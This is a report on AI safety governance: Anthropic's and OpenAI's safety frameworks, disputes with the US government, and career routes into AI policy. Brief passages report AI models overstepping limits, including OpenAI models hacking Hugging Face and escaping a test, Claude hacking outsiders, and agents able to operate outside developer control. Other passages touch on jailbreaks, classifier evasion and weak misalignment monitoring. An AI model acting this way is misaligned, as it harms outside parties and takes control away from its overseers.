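When Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed it to release such a model only with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards and after checking that the model didn't need even stronger ones. Anthropic released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May. They included classifiers (separate AI models that screen questions and answers for weapons information) and limits on how fast data could leave the computers holding the model's weights.

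Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could do this and that the main danger was large numbers of people getting around the safeguards. That may be correct, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before having to meet it, which gives outsiders reason to doubt the standard.

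| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on abilities and safeguards | Tests every six months instead of three; fewer tests fixed in advance |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | The promise to define tests for the next safety level early |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders |
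| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals | The promise to hold models back whatever competitors do |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Outside trustees can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers | None |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Disclosure of every redaction in a public Risk Report | Fully unredacted reports for all regular staff; now at least 200 employees |

Version 3.0 made the largest change, separating what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry.

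This argument is reasonable, but every competitor can use it too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A safety index gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for controls on catastrophic risk, and Forkast's report on the index quotes reviewers who described companies' retreat from earlier promises to pause as "moving goalposts".

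### Who can approve a risk

Anthropic's policy gives most of the day-to-day authority to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer interprets the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts and receives complaints about breaches. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over this post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024. People hired to work on the policy can write the analysis, but founders have made the final decisions.

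The chief executive and the officer jointly approve each Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. They also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees help choose the board, but only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous. Only the board can approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trustees. The policy has no general procedure for granting exceptions, but it can change quickly, and it went through five versions in the first seven months of 2026.

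Other staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

Framework staff can cite the deadlines in Anthropic's public safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, when they compete for money and engineers. One goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around the biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in the company's bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and under the policy such goals are not hard commitments.

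### What METR found, and the research threshold

Framework staff have to show their reasoning in Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model did behave badly.

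METR reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

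The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions were changed. The result resembles METR's verdict on the previous Risk Report in May, when METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risks of automated research but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. Being right for poor reasons is a serious weakness here, because an argument that relies on models' low ability will stop holding as they improve.

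The policy sets a threshold for when AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically. One way to meet it is for the rate of progress to double, with automation plausibly the main cause. In Anthropic's example, a company in a normal year uses three times as much computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a 3 × 3 = 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere and left overall progress steady.

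On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, according to its amended share prospectus, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The day before it told investors, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy counts progress that Anthropic either observes or expects.

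Once the threshold is met, the policy requires Anthropic to delay its most capable models in only two situations: when it has a clear lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it doesn't match. Otherwise, Anthropic mainly promises to improve security, keep fuller records of its AI development and publish reviewed reports.

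Amodei went further at the end of the month. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The pause looks more like the chief executive's choice than the result of a rule. It also applies only to general release, so the company can still train new models and use them internally.

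### OpenAI's policy researchers and safety teams

OpenAI had policy researchers years before it had a safety framework. In 2019 they included Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Miles Brundage, who had joined the year before. They worked on the release of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI published in stages over nine months while watching for misuse. Brundage later led the policy research team and helped start the company's programme of testing by outside experts and its system cards, which describe a model's risks at release. These are among the clearest examples of policy staff changing how a company works, and other developers now publish system cards too.

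In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Despite this promise, OpenAI split up the team in May 2024, when both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike, who joined Anthropic within weeks, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Nobody outside the company could check whether OpenAI had provided the promised computing power.

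Brundage left that October. By then he was senior adviser for AGI readiness, advising on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AI that could match people at most work. He said he wanted more time for research on issues that affect the whole industry, and more freedom to publish than a prominent company would allow. He also thought that people would see him as less biased if he were independent, and that he had already done much of what he had joined OpenAI to do. In his view, neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier developer, nor the world was ready. OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team and moved its members to other teams.

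His departure is mixed evidence about whether the job was useful. He stayed for six years and left partly because he thought his knowledge would be more useful outside. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI companies. But someone whose job is to say whether a company is ready is in a weak position if he feels he has to leave to speak freely.

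OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI rated each model's risk from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if every rating was medium or below after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if every rating was high or below.

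A revision in April 2025 kept only two levels. Models rated "high" need safeguards before release, and those rated "critical" also need them during development. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and added AI self-improvement. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI said so publicly and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic first allowed for competitive pressure in its own policy ten months later.

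OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide. A board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, can stop a release. That power became harder to remove in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware made safety oversight a condition of OpenAI's corporate restructuring.

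Those who stayed have published much less about what they achieved than those who left. One exception is Joshua Achiam, who led a small team responsible for keeping OpenAI to its mission. When Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who worked on California's AI safety bills, disclosed OpenAI's subpoena in October 2025, Achiam publicly criticised the company, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". OpenAI disbanded his team in February 2026 and made him chief futurist. That month it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run its preparedness work. Dean Ball's policy and governance team, created in June, is too new to judge.

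Events have sometimes changed OpenAI's behavior more than any team did. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), the company said on 18 August, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, that it would slow its AI development while it overhauled its research and training systems. It also delayed a model release, citing a safety review. This was a policy window for any staff who had stricter procedures ready to propose.

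Other companies' models had the problem too. Earlier in the year, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside the companies could start operating without their developers' control. Forkast reports that METR found the agents had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to do so.

### Anthropic's disputes with the US government

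Anthropic's government relations staff had an especially difficult 2026. In the first dispute, the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures. The dispute also affected people who had already left the company, such as Collin Burns, who lost his post at the US testing centre in April.

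The second dispute took Anthropic's best models offline. Axios' *They screwed us* reconstructs it from anonymous sources on both sides. In late May or early June, the administration threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the customer was a global telecoms company, and that Anthropic withdrew its access without needing to be threatened.

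On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He was worried that users could jailbreak Mythos and Fable, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so officials had reason to take the warning seriously. The next night the government imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic took both models offline.

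Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened between the call and the order. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's first position was that "this is not a real issue". The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. It called the flaw a narrow jailbreak that did not defeat its safeguards in general, according to Willison (2026).

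Officials also complained that Anthropic had not followed Trump's recent order on AI and cybersecurity, although the order's testing scheme was voluntary. The administration was therefore using its legal power over exports to punish what it saw as a failure to cooperate.

Personal relations seem to have made things worse. One source told Axios that the company and the administration "just speak in different languages". After the models went offline, Anthropic publicly dismissed Amazon's report and enlisted a security expert whom officials regarded as a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that, because no model may ever resist every jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude. If so, the flaw alone can't explain why the response was so severe. But officials who had acted hastily also had a motive to blame Anthropic's behavior, and the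 company's support for regulation had annoyed the administration long before June.

The following Monday, Anthropic sent technical staff to the Commerce Department: Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities; Dave Orr, the head of safeguards; and Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher. In a crisis, the people who understood the safeguards had to handle government relations. Willison points out that Graham had experience of both technical and government work, having been a special adviser to the British prime minister Boris Johnson. The suspension did not last, and by November Anthropic had released a newer version of Mythos.

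### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Government relations staff often give legislators draft text, but outsiders can rarely compare it with a company's public statements. The draft would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require evaluators to have a licence. It would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

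Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have replaced. Calvin included the draft in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. He also objected to the company's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, and to a letter telling Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of "misconfiguration". Anthropic later retreated from that letter.

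Amodei replied publicly and at length. He accepted that the company could have handled the bill and the letter better, but defended the policy rewrite as necessary flexibility. He listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political support, including backing SB 53, adopting strict biological safeguards, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions hurt Anthropic, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them. The list is evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's lobbyists circulated a bill that made dangerous models so hard to block.

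The company's position became more demanding in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legislation requiring risk assessments, audits, and evaluators who work inside companies with access similar to an employee's. The legislation would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and let governments control the pace of development. The criticism may have contributed to this change, but Amodei had already called for embedded evaluators and a slower pace earlier in the autumn.

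His broader defence is what he calls a "race to the top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from several people. The main difficulty, he admits, is that the strategy works best for the leading company, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The account of what happens when candidates do this is his own, and he has an obvious interest in believing it.

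### Moves from government and the charge of capture

Both companies have hired widely from government.

| Person | Government post | Company post |
|---|---|---|
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council technology director, 2021–25 | Anthropic, national security policy, 2025 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Head of the US testing centre, 2024–25 | Anthropic, programmes for public benefit, 2025 |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister, 2022–24 | Anthropic, part-time senior adviser, 2025 |
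| Chris Liddell | White House deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic, board member, 2026 |
| Logan Graham | Special adviser to Boris Johnson | Anthropic, head of dangerous-ability testing |
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the National Security Agency, 2018–24 | OpenAI, board member, 2024 |
| Sasha Baker | Senior Pentagon policy official, until 2024 | OpenAI, national security policy, 2024 |
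| Ronnie Chatterji | White House coordinator for chip subsidies, 2022–23 | OpenAI, chief economist, 2024 |
| George Osborne | British finance minister, 2010–16 | OpenAI, partnerships with governments, 2025 |
| Dean Ball | White House AI adviser, 2025 | OpenAI, AI policy and internal governance, 2026 |

Most of them went into government relations, national security or board posts, where their contacts are useful. Graham is the only one whose main job is testing models.

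Critics say such staff help companies capture their regulators, so that officials serve the industry they oversee. One version of this charge came in October 2025 from David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, who accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He argued that the company frightens officials into passing rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Amodei replied that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53, which it supported, exempts smaller companies from its main duties. This is a good answer as far as SB 53 is concerned.

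Safety campaigners make the opposite charge, that companies use their access to keep rules weak. The leaked bill and OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act give this charge some support. The companies reply that they know the technology best and that officials need their expertise. 80,000 Hours says that companies may understand the risks better than anyone else, but may also have too much at stake to argue reliably for the public interest. It adds that people with strong ties to a company may find it hard to conclude that AI development should slow down, or to say so.

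Sunak is an awkward case because his government created the British institute that now tests Anthropic's models. Britain's appointments watchdog told him not to lobby the government for the company for two years after he left office. He said he would advise on broad strategy, not British policy, and would give his pay to charity. These limits address direct lobbying, but current officials can still see that AI companies hire people like them.

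### How voluntary promises became legal duties

Before 2026, someone who thought a company was ignoring its own safety framework could complain internally, resign or talk to a journalist. Since the start of 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state can fine them if they don't. Developers can still amend their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

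The law also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so it most directly protects framework staff. Developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise such concerns internally.

Wording that policy employees wrote as internal guidance can now lead to accusations that their company broke the law. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities "high", and the group argued that the company's safety framework therefore required extra safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods.

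The EU code of practice covers more of how companies organise this work. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised under it to assign clear responsibility for managing systemic risks and to give the people responsible enough staff, money and access to information. A safety team that lacks computing power can now cite this commitment, which the AI Office may ask about. From January 2027, the RAISE Act will also give someone at each company 72 hours to decide whether an event is a reportable incident.

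Companies also have a reason to promise less when their promises are legally enforceable. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Calvin complains that the compliance framework is weaker and contains nothing binding on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Framework staff at Anthropic therefore work with two documents, and the company can change the more ambitious one without answering to a regulator.

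## How people reached influential posts

Some people in these cases took more than a decade to get a say over AI policy, and others got one without ever having worked in government. The table lists fifteen of them, roughly from fastest to slowest. The years run from a person's first job in government, policy research or AI, unless the entry gives another starting point, to the first post where they could shape an AI rule, test or company policy. Employers rarely explain why they hired someone, so the reasons given are mostly inferred from what each person had done before.

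| Person | First relevant job | Years until a post with a real say | What probably got them the job | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Technology investor | No earlier policy job | Standing in the industry; Trump's trust | About 14 months |
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investor | No earlier policy job; 2 months after his essay on AI | Public writing; knowledge of AI companies | Since June 2023, through a change of government |
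| Dean Ball | Think-tank research | 5 months after his AI safety proposal | Public writing; conservative politics | 4 months |
| Saif Khan | Chip research at CSET | About 2 | Specialist research | About 4 years, in two jobs |
| Alex Bores | Palantir | 2, from joining the Assembly to his AI bill | Election; technical skill | 4 years |
| Collin Burns | Research at AI companies | A few | Technical skill | 4 days |
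| Kai Zenner | Research at a foundation close to his party | 4, from joining Voss's office to the AI Act | Policy knowledge; party ties | At least 6 years |
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council | At least 4 | Earlier service there; research | 4 years |
| Ben Buchanan | Academic research | About 5 | Specialist research; a patron | Nearly 4 years |
| Laura Caroli | Italian parliamentary committee | About 7, from joining Benifei to the AI Act | Experience of parliaments | 10 years |
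| Scott Wiener | City supervisor | 7, from joining the state Senate to SB 1047 | Election; party work | 10 years |
| Paul Christiano | Research at OpenAI | About 7 | Technical skill | Over 2 years by July 2026 |
| Miles Brundage | US Energy Department | Several | Policy research | 6 years |
| Jason Matheny | Research at Oxford on catastrophic risks | At least 12 | Research; running a government agency | About 15 months |
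| Gabriele Mazzini | EU official | 16 | Experience of EU institutions and technology | 7 years |

The table includes only people who got the job, because hardly anyone writes about those who tried the same routes and failed. Nobody knows how many people tried each route, so the table can show how successful people got in, but not how likely a route is to work. Suppose 200 people write AI newsletters, 20 study chip supply chains, and two from each group reach the White House. Each group would fill two rows, although the chip researchers succeeded at ten times the rate.

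### How often each route appears

Specialist research was the most common route. Six of the fifteen relied mainly on it: Matheny, Buchanan, Khan, Christiano, Brundage and Burns. Several chose their subject before it was popular. Buchanan, for example, was explaining machine learning to policymakers by about 2016. A newcomer today would need a narrower subject to get the same head start. Burns lost his post despite his expertise, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic.

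Buchanan also had a patron in Matheny, who held three White House posts at once across the science office and the National Security Council, according to CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles*. Matheny hired Buchanan from CSET, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan, and the government reimbursed the university each month.

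Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that AI specialists hired this way might serve their organisations' funders. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

Khan may have got his job in a similar way, but Chhabra entered the White House two months before Matheny did. Depending on one person is also risky. Two TechCongress fellows whom Congress hired in 2025 work for members who leave office in January.

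Public writing clearly helped Ball and Hogarth, but both had other advantages. Ball was a conservative whom a Republican White House could trust, and Hogarth had invested in AI companies. This route probably has the most failures that go unnoticed, since anyone can start a newsletter.

Zenner, Caroli, Chhabra and Mazzini were each already working in the institution that took up AI, or returned to it. Bores and Wiener won elections. Bores has technical knowledge, which is rare among American politicians, but he lost his race for Congress. The career guide *US electoral politics* reports that in recent years fewer than 10% of House members had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

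Sacks had been chief operating officer of PayPal before Trump chose him (Axios, 2024). His appointment and Hogarth's are evidence against the advice to enter government early, but only for people whom a president or prime minister already knows of.

None of the fifteen came through Horizon or TechCongress, but this is weak evidence against fellowships because both programmes are fairly new and mostly place people in junior jobs. Older fellowships have led to the White House. Kumar Garg, who became a deputy to the Obama official Tom Kalil, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Doing Big Things in Policy* being on a "fellowship salary" at the White House.

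Promotion from personal to committee staff doesn't appear in the table either, although 80,000 Hours calls it a common path. This may be because journalists seldom name committee aides. For example, the aides who reportedly helped add the ban on state AI laws remain anonymous.

### Judging an early job

80,000 Hours suggests asking four questions about an early job: whom you will meet, what you will learn about policymaking, which skills you will develop, and how strong a credential the job will be. The cases best support asking the first question. Khan worked alongside Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan at CSET, and all four were working in the White House by the end of 2021. Khan couldn't have known this would happen when he took the CSET job. Because such outcomes are hard to predict, 80,000 Hours recommends meeting a wide range of people instead of guessing which ones will matter.

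80,000 Hours estimates that someone trying to enter a new part of Washington policy may need 20 to 30 informal conversations. TechCongress' *How Can Engineers Break Into Tech Policy?* (2025) encourages engineers to seek such conversations with people in both parties, and reports that almost everyone its writer contacted was happy to talk.

Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free website with more than 100 guides, helps with practical questions, such as what a particular office does or which jobs a foreigner can hold. Horizon runs the site, so the advice comes from people who select fellows but also want more applicants.

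Brundage (2024), in *FAQs and general advice on AI policy*, calls written work the "currency" of AI policy careers. He advises people to read widely but become known for one subject, and to apply for jobs even if they don't meet every listed requirement. He warns against planning for one dream job, because many of the field's employers hadn't existed a few years earlier. Khan's and Ball's careers fit this advice. His advice suits researchers better than future congressional aides, whose best work usually appears under a politician's name.

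Brundage also had the impression, though not from data, that the field had too many junior applicants for each job and too few senior researchers who could work without supervision. If he is right, a year as an engineer or product manager may be more useful than a year waiting for a junior AI policy job.

### Kalil's methods, applied to an AI problem

Kalil's career began in the summer of 1987, when he volunteered for Michael Dukakis's presidential campaign. Few people were competing for places then, and the campaign needed someone who knew about trade. Dukakis lost, but some of Kalil's colleagues later worked for Bill Clinton and recommended him. By 1993, still in his twenties, he was working in the White House, where he spent 16 years under two presidents. He told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government*, that he had been lucky several times and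 that campaign work was a high-variance choice.

His 2017 essay on policy entrepreneurs, whose opening appears in The Living Library's *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House*, describes a job that extends well beyond having ideas to comparing options, helping leaders reach a sound decision, making sure agencies carry it out and monitoring the results.

In *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment*, Kalil describes a way to turn a concern into a plan. He asks readers to imagine a laptop that makes any press release come true. The release must name each organisation involved and what it will do, and each must plausibly be willing and able to do it.

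An official at the US testing centre might want to learn quickly when a model escapes from a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. The official could start with the headline "AI companies will report escaped models within 72 hours" and then fill in the rest.

| Organisation | What it agrees to do | Why it might agree |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | Send the centre a short report within 72 hours | Federal guidance already recommends telling the government, and New York will require reports of some incidents from January |
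| The testing centre | Read reports at once and protect trade secrets | It could design better tests |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Warn organisations the model may have attacked | Protecting networks is its job |

The next step is to "talk to who owns the paper", as Kalil advises in Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*. This means working out which document has to change and who is editing it. Here, the centre's voluntary testing agreements with companies are a better choice than the FRONTIER Act, because the centre can renegotiate them without a new law. The Act's sponsors control its text, and Congress might never pass it.

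Kalil also advises making it easy for people to help, so the official should bring the colleague who handles the agreements a draft clause and a one-page reporting form. Before the meeting ends, they should agree on who does what next, and the official should check a week or two later that it has been done. Kalil found that an agency that heard from the White House only once might assume the request wasn't a priority. He also saw people spend a long time on reports whose publication solved nothing, and the same might happen if the official wrote a study of incident reporting instead.

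Even with this method, the person who holds a document may not control the decision. In May 2026, Trump cancelled the AI order of his own White House staff. Political officials above the centre could likewise reject the clause in this example, and companies could define an escape so narrowly that they rarely had to report one. Kalil himself warns against pushing a solution without reasonable evidence that it will work.

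Outsiders can do the same exercise, but Kalil told the podcast Clearer Thinking that they need at least one partner inside government. Wiener was that partner for Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who worked on California's AI safety bills.

The right approach also depends on how an institution makes decisions. Kalil told Wiblin and Harris that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had a $3.5 billion budget and ended its projects after four years. That freed about $875 million a year for new projects. Programme managers propose these projects, so someone who wants DARPA to fund AI safety research should look for a scientist willing to become one and propose it.

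### General experience or AI expertise

Most entry-level policy jobs don't focus on AI, and 80,000 Hours advises newcomers to put general career capital before specialisation. The cases suggest that whether to specialise early depends on the job. People who passed or negotiated laws were mostly generalists. Wiener had spent years on housing and Caroli had covered consumer protection and defence, so both knew how to get legislation passed before AI became important. Work on chip controls and model testing needed specialists like Khan and Christiano, whose knowledge would have taken a generalist years to acquire.

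Both kinds of preparation are risky, because a generalist needs a boss who gets a leading role on AI, and a specialist needs the government to take up their subject.

### A doctorate or a short master's

80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees* recommends a policy master's degree for most people who want to advance in American policy work. These degrees usually take two years, though some take nine months. A law degree takes three years, and an American doctorate often takes five or six. Many Washington universities hold evening classes, so students can work in policy while they study. The guide suggests working for one to three years first, because people who go straight from college often don't yet know what they want to do.

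A graduate degree matters more in think tanks and the executive branch than in Congress. The guide doesn't generally recommend getting a science or engineering doctorate just to enter policy, but several people in the table have doctorates, including Matheny, Buchanan and Caroli. Matheny was working in government before he had his. He joined IARPA in 2009 and finished the degree in 2013.

Brundage is less wary of doctorates, because students can leave partway through and keep the skills they have gained. Nitarshan Rajkumar, for example, helped found Britain's AI taskforce without waiting to finish his doctorate.

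### Joining a party or staying neutral

According to 80,000 Hours, congressional aides rarely switch parties, so their first choice of party matters. Political appointees also need the right party affiliation, but they make up only about a tenth of White House staff. The rest are career officials, who must advance the president's policies whatever their own views.

Political affiliation helped Ball and Kalil get their posts. Neutral posts tend to last longer, and Christiano kept his when the presidency changed parties. But Burns's experience suggests that a person's employer can count as an affiliation, even in a technical job.

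People who haven't decided between these paths can keep both open by not donating to candidates. People with strong party loyalties lose less by committing early, as long as they can find other work when their party is out of power.

### Citizenship and security clearance

Foreigners cannot hold most federal jobs, though many think tanks hire them and some congressional offices can employ permanent residents. Only US citizens can get a security clearance, which gives access to classified information, and an agency must sponsor them for a job that requires one before they can apply. Clearances can take several months or longer, according to *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), and 80,000 Hours warns that the wait for White House jobs can exceed a year.

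Many people wrongly assume they would be denied a security clearance. According to the toolkit, dual citizenship, debt, mental health treatment and past drug use do not automatically disqualify an applicant. There is no list of banned countries. Current drug use generally does disqualify people, including marijuana use in states where it is legal. Lying about past drug use can hurt an applicant's chances more than the use itself.

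AI researchers may have more to declare than most applicants. They must list close or continuing foreign contacts, which could include long-standing collaborators abroad. A large stake in a foreign company may also raise questions about divided interests.

### If the main decisions are three years away

Whether to follow 80,000 Hours' advice against long degrees depends on how likely important AI policy decisions are to come early. The table illustrates this with someone who must choose in December 2026 between a six-year doctorate and a job in a congressional office. It gives invented chances that this person will hold an influential post when the decisions come.

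| | Decisions within 3 years | Decisions after about 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Staff job now | 10% | 15% |
| Six-year doctorate | 2% | 25% |

If *p* is the probability that the decisions come within three years, the staff job gives a chance of 10*p* + 15(1 − *p*) per cent, and the doctorate gives 2*p* + 25(1 − *p*) per cent. The two are equal when 8*p* = 10(1 − *p*), or *p* = 10/18, about 56%. Someone who is 80% sure of early decisions has an 11% chance with the staff job and 6.6% with the doctorate. Someone who is only 30% sure has a better chance with the doctorate, at 18.1%, than with the staff job, at 13.5%.

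The answer also depends on how much the doctorate raises the later chance. If it raised that chance only to 20%, the break-even point would fall to 5/13, or about 38%.

In this example, someone who takes the staff job loses ten percentage points if the decisions come later, when a doctorate would have helped more. They can recover some of that loss by taking a part-time master's degree. Someone who takes the doctorate and misses the decisions loses eight points, and can't influence those decisions afterwards. The student could leave the doctorate early, but offices may already have filled their posts with more experienced people.

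Recent history supports both studying first and starting work immediately, since neither choice would have missed every important decision. A student who began a six-year doctorate in autumn 2019 would have finished in autumn 2025, after the chip controls, Biden's order, the EU AI Act and Ball's Action Plan, but in time for the final negotiations over New York's RAISE Act and all the disputes of 2026. Someone who had believed every year since 2019 that the decisive moment was three years away might never have stopped to study anything in depth.

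A part-time master's degree in Washington partly avoids this problem. Someone who starts a congressional staff job in January 2027 and a two-year evening course that autumn would finish the degree in 2029, within the three years, and would by then have more than two years of experience in Congress.

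## What lasted when governments changed

Anyone who takes a policy job in Washington in January 2027 will see a new president within about two years. The cases already include three changes of power: the European elections of June 2024, which led to a new Commission that December; Britain's general election in July 2024; and Trump's return to office in January 2025.

### What survived, and in what legal form

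A policy might survive because its legal form makes it hard to undo, because both sides of politics support it, or because the new leaders find it useful. The table compares these explanations for twelve pieces of work that went through a change of power. The third and fourth columns are rough judgements.

| Work | Legal form | Support across parties | Use to the new leaders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
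| Biden's 2023 AI order | Executive order | Little | None; Republicans had promised to repeal it | Revoked on the first day |
| Reporting rule for large models | Proposed regulation | Little | None | Never finished |
| AI diffusion rule | Regulation | Little | Limited sales they wanted | Not enforced |
| Limits on chip sales to China | Regulation | Broad | Limited sales they wanted | Loosened |
| Chipmaking equipment controls | Regulation | Broad | Kept a lead over China | Largely kept |
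| Chief AI officers and lists of AI uses | Budget office memos, partly statute | Broad | Spread AI through agencies | Kept |
| Synthetic DNA screening | Conditions on federal funding | Broad | Biosecurity | Still in use in August 2026 |
| US testing centre | Office without its own statute | Some | Tested Chinese models | Kept and renamed |
| Company testing agreements | Voluntary agreement | Some | Gave access to new models | Renegotiated; three companies added |
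| British testing institute | Office without its own statute | Broad | National security | Kept and renamed |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Statute | Broad | Oversight of powerful models | Kept on schedule |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Statute | Broad | Burdened businesses they wanted to help | Postponed |

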